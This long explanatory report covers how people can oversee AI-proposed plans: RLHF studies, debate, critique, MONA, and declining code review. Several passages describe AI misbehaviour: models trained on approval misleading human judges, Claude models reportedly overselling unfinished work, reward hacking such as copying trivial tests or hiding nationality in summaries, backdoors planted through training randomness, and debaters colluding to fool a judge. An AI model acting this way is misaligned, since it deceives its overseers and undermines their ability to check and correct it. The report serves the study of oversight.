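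| Task and source of approval | Rise in human approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The judges were not taking less care, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people much less often. This suggests that flaws in the approval signal were the cause.

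*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid*, a 2026 follow-up by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputes how much the experiment shows about ordinary training. It found that the experiment's code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models didn't see the passages at all. Training could only make the answers sound right, because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't check its answers. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment, their trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

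They then fixed the version that used general preferences by giving both models the full passages, switching to a newer language model and letting it reason before answering. Training on approval now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passages.

Wen's team defended the design in a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, saying that shortened inputs are common in training and that real judges often have no time to check an answer against a long document. That fairly describes many judges, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

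The critics didn't repeat the test with human judges, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining mistakes were more convincing than before. Even if its mistakes were more convincing, people might have approved fewer wrong answers overall. Before training, about 48% of the model's answers were wrong, and people approved about 47% of those, so roughly 22 answers in every 100 were both wrong and approved. After the original training, about 35 in every 100 were. If the repaired model was wrong 28% of the time and its mistakes were as convincing as those made after the original training, people would have approved about 20 wrong answers in every 100.

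Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming task. They found shortened inputs there too, in about a third of cases, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence that training on approval can make mistakes harder to spot. The two studies suggest that such training improves the work when the evaluator can tell whether it is right, and mainly improves how the work looks when the evaluator can't. A manager who approves flood plans before anyone builds them is closer to the second situation.

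*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a more recent but less systematic report from Redwood Research, describes something similar in much stronger models. A researcher who had worked extensively with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 wrote that they often oversold unfinished work and played down problems. Their output seemed to be improving faster in appearance than in quality. This behavior was worst on long tasks that a program could not easily check. In some of this work, a reviewer's rating was only weakly related to real progress, partly because attempts that cheated achieved less but looked better. The report describes the same pattern as the trap example but gives no numbers to show how strong it was.

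Redwood's researcher suspects that the cause is training that rewards apparent success on hard-to-grade tasks, but doesn't think the systems were following a deliberate plan to deceive. The systems usually admitted that a task was unfinished when asked directly. These are one person's impressions from unusually difficult work. The researcher estimated a roughly 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year for work of similar difficulty, but was much less optimistic about tasks on which experts disagree and checking is barely easier than doing, which describes many large plans.

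### Does skill at persuasion carry over to plans?

A proposer can also win approval by arguing for its plan. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first, each person rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

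Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further towards the position being argued than a chat about an unrelated subject did. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, an AI system raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

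The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

People could barely tell who was giving them false information, which is a more worrying result for judges of plans. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

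These conversations differ from judging a plan. The topics were political positions with no correct answer, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily a mistake. People heard one side for about 14 minutes, had nothing at stake and could not consult a colleague. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, whereas a city would presumably ask for an honest assessment. A manager with months to decide, a stated standard and engineers to consult should be harder to mislead. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller with people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

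Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A manager could therefore wait before she signs, and ask for a short proposal whose claims her staff have time to check. Waiting would do less to protect her if the proposal left out a flaw, such as the weakness in the tunnel's power supply, because there would be no false claim to check and no persuasive effect to fade.

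## Can AI help people judge plans they could not judge alone?

Christiano expects most hidden flaws to be easy to confirm once someone points them out, so he would use AI systems to help people find them. If a second system told the manager that the tunnel's substation floods before the pumps do, she could confirm it within minutes by checking their heights on a map.

Wentworth answered that flaws nobody can confirm would also go unnoticed. Christiano replied that people can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and see how common those are. This works better for software than for flood defences, where people may be unable to settle whether a flaw is real before a flood happens.

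### Asking a second system for faults

The simplest form of help is critique, in which an AI system lists possible faults in a piece of work and a person checks each one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People read summaries of long passages and wrote down every fault they could find. Half worked alone, while the others also saw up to eight criticisms from a language model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

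Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers later checked whether readers had found the fault they had hidden.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With AI criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden faults found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Across all the summaries, people with help found about 50% more faults and took little extra time. Most of the additional faults were minor, though people also found more of the serious ones.

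If a proposer hid one flaw in each of five plans, and the manager found hidden flaws as often as these readers did, help would raise her chance of catching at least one from 79% to 95%. But if she is deciding whether to approve a single plan that nobody can undo, she has a 55% chance of missing its flaw even with help.

The experiment also doesn't show that critique can make up for missing knowledge. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike calls the result surprisingly strong, because the task wasn't hard for people and the model was no better at it than they were. He suggests that the readers may not have been very careful. Saunders and colleagues had told them to read only as much of each passage as they needed. The model's criticisms may therefore have pointed out flaws that the readers could have found themselves by reading more carefully. The manager, however, may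 lack the engineering knowledge to confirm a fault in a tunnel.

To be useful, a critic must also report the faults it can detect. Suppose a model recognises 80 of 100 bad plans as bad, but can name a fault that a person could check in only 60 of those 80. For the other 20, the manager gets a warning without a reason. Saunders and colleagues measured this kind of gap and found no clear sign that it narrows as models get larger. Leike wrote that the gap was surprisingly small and that his team had struggled to reproduce it in other tasks, but he was worried that it didn't shrink.

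Christiano has suggested training the planner and its critic as parts of one model, so that both learn from the same data and the planner has no source of information that the critic lacks. The planner might still use knowledge that never appears in the critic's output, and Christiano has said that his research focuses on that case.

More capable models also write answers that are harder to fault. In Saunders and colleagues' study, people found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's answers but in more than 30% of the strongest model's. The models' ability to criticise their own answers improved even faster. But these models had learned by copying human examples, and the researchers did not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning, which can make mistakes more convincing.

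Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a checklist display in 2026, but it didn't help people catch more wrong answers, perhaps because it relied on the agent's own record. A critic is more useful if it looks for evidence outside the plan, such as the height of the substation.

Leike gives an example of a flaw that an evaluator would probably miss without AI help. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden behaviour in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. Someone who didn't know this was possible could read the training code closely and see nothing wrong.

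### Letting two systems argue

Criticisms can be flawed too. A critic might tell the manager that the gates plan will fail because the reservoirs empty too slowly, and she may not know whether that is true. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes letting another AI system answer the criticism, then letting the critic reply, until the dispute reaches a point that a person can settle.

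Suppose the manager asks which of her five plans is best. One system picks the basin and another picks the gates, and they take turns making short statements to persuade her. The basin's advocate objects that forecasters may not see a storm coming in time to empty the reservoirs. The gates' advocate replies that emptying them takes two days and that forecasters have seen every large storm at least three days ahead. The basin's advocate argues that the outlet pipes are too narrow to empty them that quickly. The gates' advocate then points to a test in which engineers emptied one of the reservoirs in 40 hours.

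The manager looks up the test and declares the winner to be the advocate who gave her the most useful, true information. Developers would train both systems over many debates so that each learns to give answers it can defend. After training, the city could ask for an answer without holding a debate every time.

A full comparison of the two plans might involve hundreds of arguments, but this debate followed only one. Irving and colleagues reason that the basin's advocate would have used a stronger objection if it had known one. An advocate that switches from one objection to another has admitted that the first one failed, and should lose. If both systems argue as well as possible, the line of argument they choose is evidence about all the others, just as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was best.

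### What the debate theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE (the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory), there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer if both debaters play optimally. A judge who only checks a single system's proof can handle problems in NP. Checking a looping plan is one of the problems in PSPACE.

A debate can save the judge a lot of work. The flood model had 40 yes-or-no facts, all set by chance, and the question was whether the city stays dry in more than half of about a trillion cases. Irving and colleagues describe a method for counting prime numbers that also works here. One debater claims that the city stays dry in 700 billion cases, and says how many of those have the main pump working and how many have it broken. The manager checks that the two numbers add up to 700 billion. If they do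 but the total is false, at least one of them must be false, and the opponent picks a false one. The debater then splits that number according to the next fact. After 40 splits, the manager has checked 40 additions and has only one case to run through the model, instead of about a trillion.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that debates can be even shorter. If a debate can decide a problem, it can do so in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds only a fixed number of steps.

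"Optimal" is a very strong assumption in the theorem. To pick the false number, the opponent has to know the true one, which might take hundreds of billions of runs of the model. That would be an obstacle for a real system, but the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power.

The judge is also idealised, as a program that always evaluates the last step correctly and ignores everything else it has heard. The question must also be stated exactly. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, which Irving and colleagues call belief bias. If the manager has always distrusted weather forecasts, a record of successful forecasts may not change her mind. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges or training people to judge better. They describe the theorem as an analogy, and their hope for real debates rests on a separate claim, that lying is harder than refuting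 a lie, which they say only experiments can test.

In their own experiment, the judge was a computer program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, it sided with the honest one on 88.9% of the images. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the program chose among ten digits in the first case and between two in the second. Choosing between two is easier, but the researchers counted an image as a failure if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. The debaters also couldn't lie about a pixel, whereas an advocate for the basin could misreport a test. Irving and colleagues informally tried a similar game with human judges, in which human debaters argued about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and found it extremely difficult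 to lie successfully.

### Arguments whose error nobody can find

Debate can fail when both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither can find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, which would take far too long.

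The same thing could happen with a flood plan. Suppose the tunnel's advocate supports its budget with 1,000 separate cost estimates. A critic may know that nearly every tunnel of this kind has cost twice its budget, but not know which estimates are too low. If only a few are badly wrong, the critic will probably challenge a sound one and lose. The manager can't side with the critic whenever it says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say that about any long, correct argument.

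Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments where people debated physics questions. The problem also limits Christiano's reply to Wentworth, because the ease of confirming a flaw once someone points it out doesn't help the judge if nobody can do so.

One remedy is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that the honest side can then win with limited computing. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person could check may be far too long for an AI system to write, even if the system's own reasoning is short.

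### Making the proposer find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to keep debates short by giving the two systems different jobs. A prover divides its argument into a few parts. An estimator estimates the probability that each part is true, without having to find the mistake. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities, marks it as too high or too low, and divides that part further. At the end, a person checks one small claim.

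Suppose the case for the tunnel rests on 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The prover divides the claims into four groups, and the estimator gives each group a 25% chance of containing the false one. The prover argues that one group is sound. It is probably right, but it gains little because the estimator had already given that group a 75% chance of being sound. After five rounds, only one claim remains, and the estimator gives it a 0.1% chance of being false. The manager finds that it is true, which is little evidence that the estimator was wrong.

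However, an estimator could raise the same doubts about a tunnel whose 1,024 claims were all true, and an honest prover would have just as much trouble refuting them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore attach two conditions to their guarantee that an honest prover wins. The prover must be able to answer every question it divides the argument into, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. They define stability using a number ρ: if each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

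Suppose the city digs five small basins, and each has at most a 5% chance of failing. If the city needs all five, ρ is 5 and the plan has at most a 25% chance of failing. If any four are enough, ρ is 2.5 and the limit is 12.5%. These limits hold even if the basins tend to fail together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method takes much less work than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts. Plans with backups are therefore easier to defend, while the method saves little work on a plan that fails if any one part fails, which is also the kind an unaided reviewer finds hardest to judge.

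If a correct argument isn't stable, the estimator can still win, so the method may reject good plans. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe kind of mistake. They prove that an estimator can match a dishonest prover on average, even when the prover's argument is unstable or confusing, without using vastly more computing power. But their bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each division. That factor is 4,096 for four parts and about a billion for ten. An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which led to an error in the main theorem, and a version from July 2026 corrects it. The proof applies to idealised debates and assumes that the person answers the last question correctly.

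### How does oversight hold up as the gap widens?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that most experiments on debate have used language models as both debaters and judges, with some positive signs. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used such judges in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* to measure what happens when the overseen system is more capable than its overseer. They measured general ability with Elo scores, the chess rating system. In a game that depended only on those scores, a player 400 points behind would have one chance in eleven of winning.

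Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths play four games, then used trends in the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in strength. A trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee a stronger one still, but every step had to succeed. A chain of two steps that each succeeded 80% of the time would succeed 64% of the time. The table gives their estimates for chains with the best number of steps.

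| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. More encouragingly, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. The results were similar on two other sets, but on a fourth, more capable judges did hardly any better. An opponent who can answer false claims may protect judges, whereas the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments heard only one side.

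Finding a fault in a program is closer to the manager's job of finding a flaw in a plan. More capable models won this game more often mainly because more of their hidden faults worked, not because the faults were harder to see. Many of the faults were obvious to people, and real attacks are more complicated. Engels and colleagues told the models to be deceptive, but a system that had learned deception in training might be better at it. They also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to fool the judge instead of exposing each other.

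### Predicting which plan will work

An outcome predictor is a model that learns from past results to forecast which of two proposals will do better. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built one to shortlist AI-generated research ideas when there are too many to test. They collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards of research results, removed the results from the descriptions, and trained a small language model to predict which method in each pair did better.

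On pairs it had not seen in training, the model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger model without the special training. If these had been ordinary random pairs, the small model's judging accuracy under the selection formula would be about 0.75 and GPT-5's about 0.34. Using the small model to choose the best of ten plans would then gain 1.16 standard deviations over a random pick, and using GPT-5 would gain 0.53. The real figures are probably lower, because Mule and colleagues sorted the pairs into groups that differed by about one, two or three standard deviations, which left out the closest pairs.

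Even so, the model did much better than the human experts in Wen and colleagues' study, whose majority vote on a similar task was no better than chance. The two studies used different pairs, so the figures don't measure exactly how far ahead the model is. Mule and colleagues report that their model's skill carried over to newer methods from other fields. But the descriptions came from published papers, so they covered methods that researchers had already refined and thought worth reporting. New proposals from an AI system would include many that nobody had tried to make work.

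Predicting how well flood defences will work would be even harder, because a predictor needs many past results to learn from. League tables of research methods contain thousands of entries, while a city may build one set of flood defences in thirty years.

### Does the person still judge the plan?

A manager who relies on a predictor mainly judges its record. She has to ask how often it has been right, on what kinds of plan, and whether this plan is like them. She can do that without understanding the plan, and a good record may be better evidence than her own opinion. But an accuracy of 77% measured on 100 past comparisons could be off by about eight percentage points either way. If the predictor had approved 300 plans and none had proved ruinous, the true rate of ruin among plans it approves could still be as high as 1%. The record also stops being a good guide once a proposer learns to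 write plans that the predictor favours, because those plans may exploit its mistakes.

Mule and colleagues also trained a version that outputs reasons for its choice. It was right 71.35% of the time, about six points less than the version without reasons. The manager could check the reasons against what she knows about the river. But if she overruled the predictor whenever she found its reasons unconvincing, she would be relying on her own judgment again, which might be less accurate.

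Critique leaves more of the judging to the person evaluating the plan, since she has to decide whether each reported fault is real. In a debate, she decides only the last disputed point and trusts that the debaters' incentives led them to the point that mattered.

| Aid | What the person judges | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Each reported fault | People looked for faults in summaries |
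| Debate | The last disputed point | Mostly AI judges, on questions with known answers |
| Prover-estimator debate | One small claim at the end | A mathematical proof |
| Outcome predictor | The predictor's record | Pairs of research methods with known results |

Critique has the best evidence of helping people, but that evidence comes only from summaries they could have checked themselves. A manager could use it now, because a criticism that names a specific fault, such as the height of the substation, gives her something to look up, and a useless one wastes only her time. Debate could in theory extend her judgment much further, but the evidence that it works comes from questions whose answers the researchers already knew. The outcome predictor is the only one of these aids tested on something close to plans, and it improves the choice by doing the judging for her.

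## What does it cost to keep people as the judges of plans?

A city could let an outcome predictor choose its flood defences instead of having a manager judge the plans. Keeping the manager as the judge has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. The system may never learn to propose good plans that she doesn't understand, judging takes up her time, and she may gradually lose the skill she needs to judge well.

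### Good plans that the system never learns to propose

A judge can reject a good plan because she doesn't see why it would work. If developers train an AI system on her approval, it also learns not to propose such plans. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately accept this loss in MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). MONA is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn rewards.

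Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each action by

reward now + expected total of all later rewards.

MONA scores it by

reward now + approval.

Approval here is the judge's estimate of how much a step will help later, made without seeing the step's results.

Suppose the city rewards a system whenever a gauge shows the river below a danger mark. The system could move the gauge to a spot where the water is always low, then collect rewards through every storm. Ordinary training credits the move with all those later rewards, so the system learns to move the gauge. Under MONA, the reward for the move depends only on how good the manager thinks it is. If she sees no benefit in moving the gauge, the system has no reason to move it, even if she doesn't realise that the move is a trick.

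Researchers call such tricks reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks in which the most rewarding trick took more than one step.

In the first task, a small language model wrote ten tests for a programming exercise and then a program to pass them. It earned up to 0.1 for writing valid, correct tests, however little they covered, and up to 1 for the share of the tests its program passed. Suppose its program would pass six of ten varied tests, but all ten copies of one easy test. Both sets are correct, so the varied tests earn a total of 0.7 and the copies earn 1.1, and ordinary training favours the copies. Under MONA, writing the tests earns 0.1 either way, so training favours neither set.

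After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was copying one trivial test ten times. For an exercise on sorting a list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did much better on a separate set that it hadn't written.

In the second task, the model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Another model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. By design, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while their finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points (0.7 − 0.3).

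With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 while incurring almost no penalties. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and then to act on that difference in tone. With MONA, it scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

In the third task, a simulated agent on a four-by-four grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game as soon as it recorded a box going in. The designers wanted the agent to score once, but it could block the camera with one box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the original team's released results. With ordinary training, the agent used the trick 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never used the trick and behaved as intended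 99.9% of the time.

MONA removes the reward for setting up a later trick, but a system can still gain by fooling the judge in a single step. If the manager approves the whole tunnel plan at once, MONA does not protect her from a plan that merely looks good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the judge can evaluate accurately.

MONA also discards good steps if the judge doesn't see their purpose. Suppose the gates plan, worth 90, must begin with a new contract with the power company that owns the reservoirs, and the manager sees only a legal bill. Ordinary training in a good simulator could credit the contract with the 90 it leads to, while MONA would count only the bill. Farquhar and colleagues concede that learning AlphaGo's 37th move this way would be difficult, if not impossible. Having the system explain each step before the manager rates it might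 save some of these plans, but would also give the system more opportunity to mislead her.

How much the judge loses depends on her foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval always equals what the best possible planner could still achieve after a step, MONA finds an optimal plan. Such a judge would be like a chess player who can evaluate every position perfectly. If approval instead equals what a particular expert would achieve by carrying on herself, the system does at least as well as the expert, and can do better by finding steps she wouldn't have thought of. Both results assume that training works perfectly. They show that a system trained with MONA can plan better than its judge, provided that she values each step correctly.

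She has to do this without seeing results. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the job and used the outcome as the approval. The trick came back because the first step could again earn credit for what followed. To keep MONA's protection, developers have to give up evidence from outcomes, which makes many plans much easier to judge.

None of the three tasks contained a good strategy that the judge would have missed, so the experiments show what MONA prevents but not how much performance is lost by using it. Farquhar and colleagues meant it for much more capable systems, whose tricks people might fail to notice. In January 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems of the day, which could do only limited harm.

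In a March 2026 follow-up, Heath tested what happens when approval is imperfect. The researchers behind the original camera task had calculated approval from the behaviour they wanted, whereas Heath used approval that a simple model had learned from examples. The best version never used the trick, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The low score could mean that imperfect approval makes an agent much less capable, but it could also reflect short training, since Heath trained each version for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath also ran most versions only once, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

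### The price of checking

Small steps mean many approvals. If a plan has 200 steps and the manager spends half an hour on each, she needs 100 hours, even if the system drew up the plan in a minute. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this imbalance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of work.)

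In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Verification means checking results, auditing how a system behaved and taking responsibility for it. Its cost doesn't fall in the same way, because it depends on human time, experience and how long people must wait to see what happens. The model sorts work into four zones based on these two costs.

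| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As automation gets cheaper, more work moves into the top row, and much of it enters the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use unverified work anyway, because a company keeps the profit while other people bear part of the harm.

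Suppose a plan from an AI system costs $1,000, that price halves every year, and an engineer paid $100 an hour needs 20 hours to judge each plan. Buying and judging a plan costs $3,000 now and would cost about $2,030 in five years, but the total can't fall below the engineer's $2,000. An engineer working 2,000 hours a year can judge 100 plans a year, whether the system produces 100 or 10,000.

That limit matters little when all the plans are for the same job. By the selection formula, a judge with an accuracy of 0.5 would gain only 0.37 standard deviations by choosing from 1,000 plans instead of 100. But if each plan is for a different job, any plan she can't get to must wait or go ahead unjudged.

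The weakest assumption in Catalini and colleagues' theory is that checking stays expensive. Lean proofs and software tests are already exceptions, and Catalini and colleagues call for investment in tools that make AI systems easier to observe, which would lower the cost of checking. They are more sceptical of AI checkers, since a checker that shares the proposer's blind spots would miss the same mistakes and give people false confidence. Their theory therefore fits best where a plan needs an unbounded check, such as whether a river model has left something out.

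### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it is merged. Like people judging plans, reviewers have to decide before they know how the change will work out, although they see finished code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

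| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person commented on | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level. Other things at the company changed too, so He and colleagues' main estimate of the AI tools' effect is smaller, at 1.46 times. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

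The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without a comment. If people were still reviewing 89% of pull requests in early 2025, the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and the number rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32% ÷ 11%).

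Catalini and colleagues' theory predicts roughly this, with human attention as the scarce resource. The cost of automation is less clear. Spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company was probably buying more AI work for each pull request, so the same amount of work may not have become more expensive. At about $19 per pull request, the tool still cost less than an hour of an engineer's time.

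### What merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down six percentage points. A steady merge rate is a poor measure of review quality, because the reviewers decide what to merge. Suppose ten of every 100 changes are faulty and reviewers catch eight of them. They merge 92 changes, two of them faulty. If 20 are faulty and reviewers still catch only eight, they again merge 92, but 12 of those are faulty.

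Reverts are more informative, because developers make them to undo a change after it has been merged. If careless review had let in many changes that quickly broke something, reverts should have become more common, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly. After merging AI-written changes, developers also made bug fixes no more often than they added new features.

But people revert code only when they notice a fault and choose to undo the change, so reverts miss security holes that nobody has found and code that will be hard to change in three years. Rapid growth can also lower the share of pull requests reverted, because new ones count immediately while their reverts may come later. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage. They also cite a controlled experiment that found no penalty when developers later built on code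 that others had written with AI help.

Review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI help closed without explicit review.

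Other measures suggest the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those from people, even though all five agents' pull requests were merged faster. The agents' work may have merged faster because their tasks were easier, as the paper suggests for one of them. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Merge speed is therefore a poor guide to how carefully people reviewed the work.

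### How developers oversee AI agents

Reviewing finished code is only one part of overseeing an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used software agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. They set limits before the agent started, worked out the plan with it, watched it act and reviewed the result, so they were still doing some of the planning themselves.

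The developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Seventeen interviews can show that experienced developers work this way, but not how often they do or how many faults they miss as a result.

Many agents also stop to ask permission before they act. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. They don't give a figure for how often people say yes, and a high figure alone wouldn't prove fatigue. If 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful user approves 98 and an inattentive one approves all 100. To tell them apart, a company would have to know which requests the user should have refused.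 The silent approvals in He and colleagues' study are similarly ambiguous, because a reviewer may approve without comment after reading every line or none.

Mitchell and colleagues add that developers in Dhanorkar's study treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. This trust can be misplaced even when the plan is good, as it was with the plan for a week in Japan. They also warn that developers may use people's approvals to train later systems. A system could then learn from a tired judge's mistakes.

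### Does a judge who stops planning lose her judgment?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents.

Catalini and colleagues worry about people who never acquire the skill. Junior staff learn to recognise bad work partly by doing routine work, so if AI systems take over that work, there will be fewer experts later. They call this the "missing junior loop". Senior staff may speed up the process by recording what they know as training data for the systems that replace them.

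If the manager lost even a moderate amount of skill, they would have to judge many more plans to do as well as before.

The evidence that this happens comes mostly from other tasks. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people who relied on automation became less vigilant and thought less critically. They also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing essays is a different skill from judging plans, and brain connectivity doesn't measure judgment. Software development is a closer comparison, and Dhanorkar and colleagues report that developers could become so distant from the code that they struggled to find and fix even simple problems. Those developers may have kept all their general skill, though, and just been unfamiliar with that particular code.

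Berg's study of circus creators and managers is even closer to the question, but it didn't follow anyone who had stopped creating. To test the claim directly, researchers could have some planners keep writing plans while others only judge AI proposals, then after a year ask both groups to judge the same plans with known outcomes.

AI tools can also help people who mostly judge work start making things again. At He and colleagues' company, managers' pull requests rose by about 86% after they started using AI, the largest increase of any group. He and colleagues think the tools let managers who had written little code contribute more. Whether contributing this way keeps their judgment sharp depends on how much of the thinking they do themselves.

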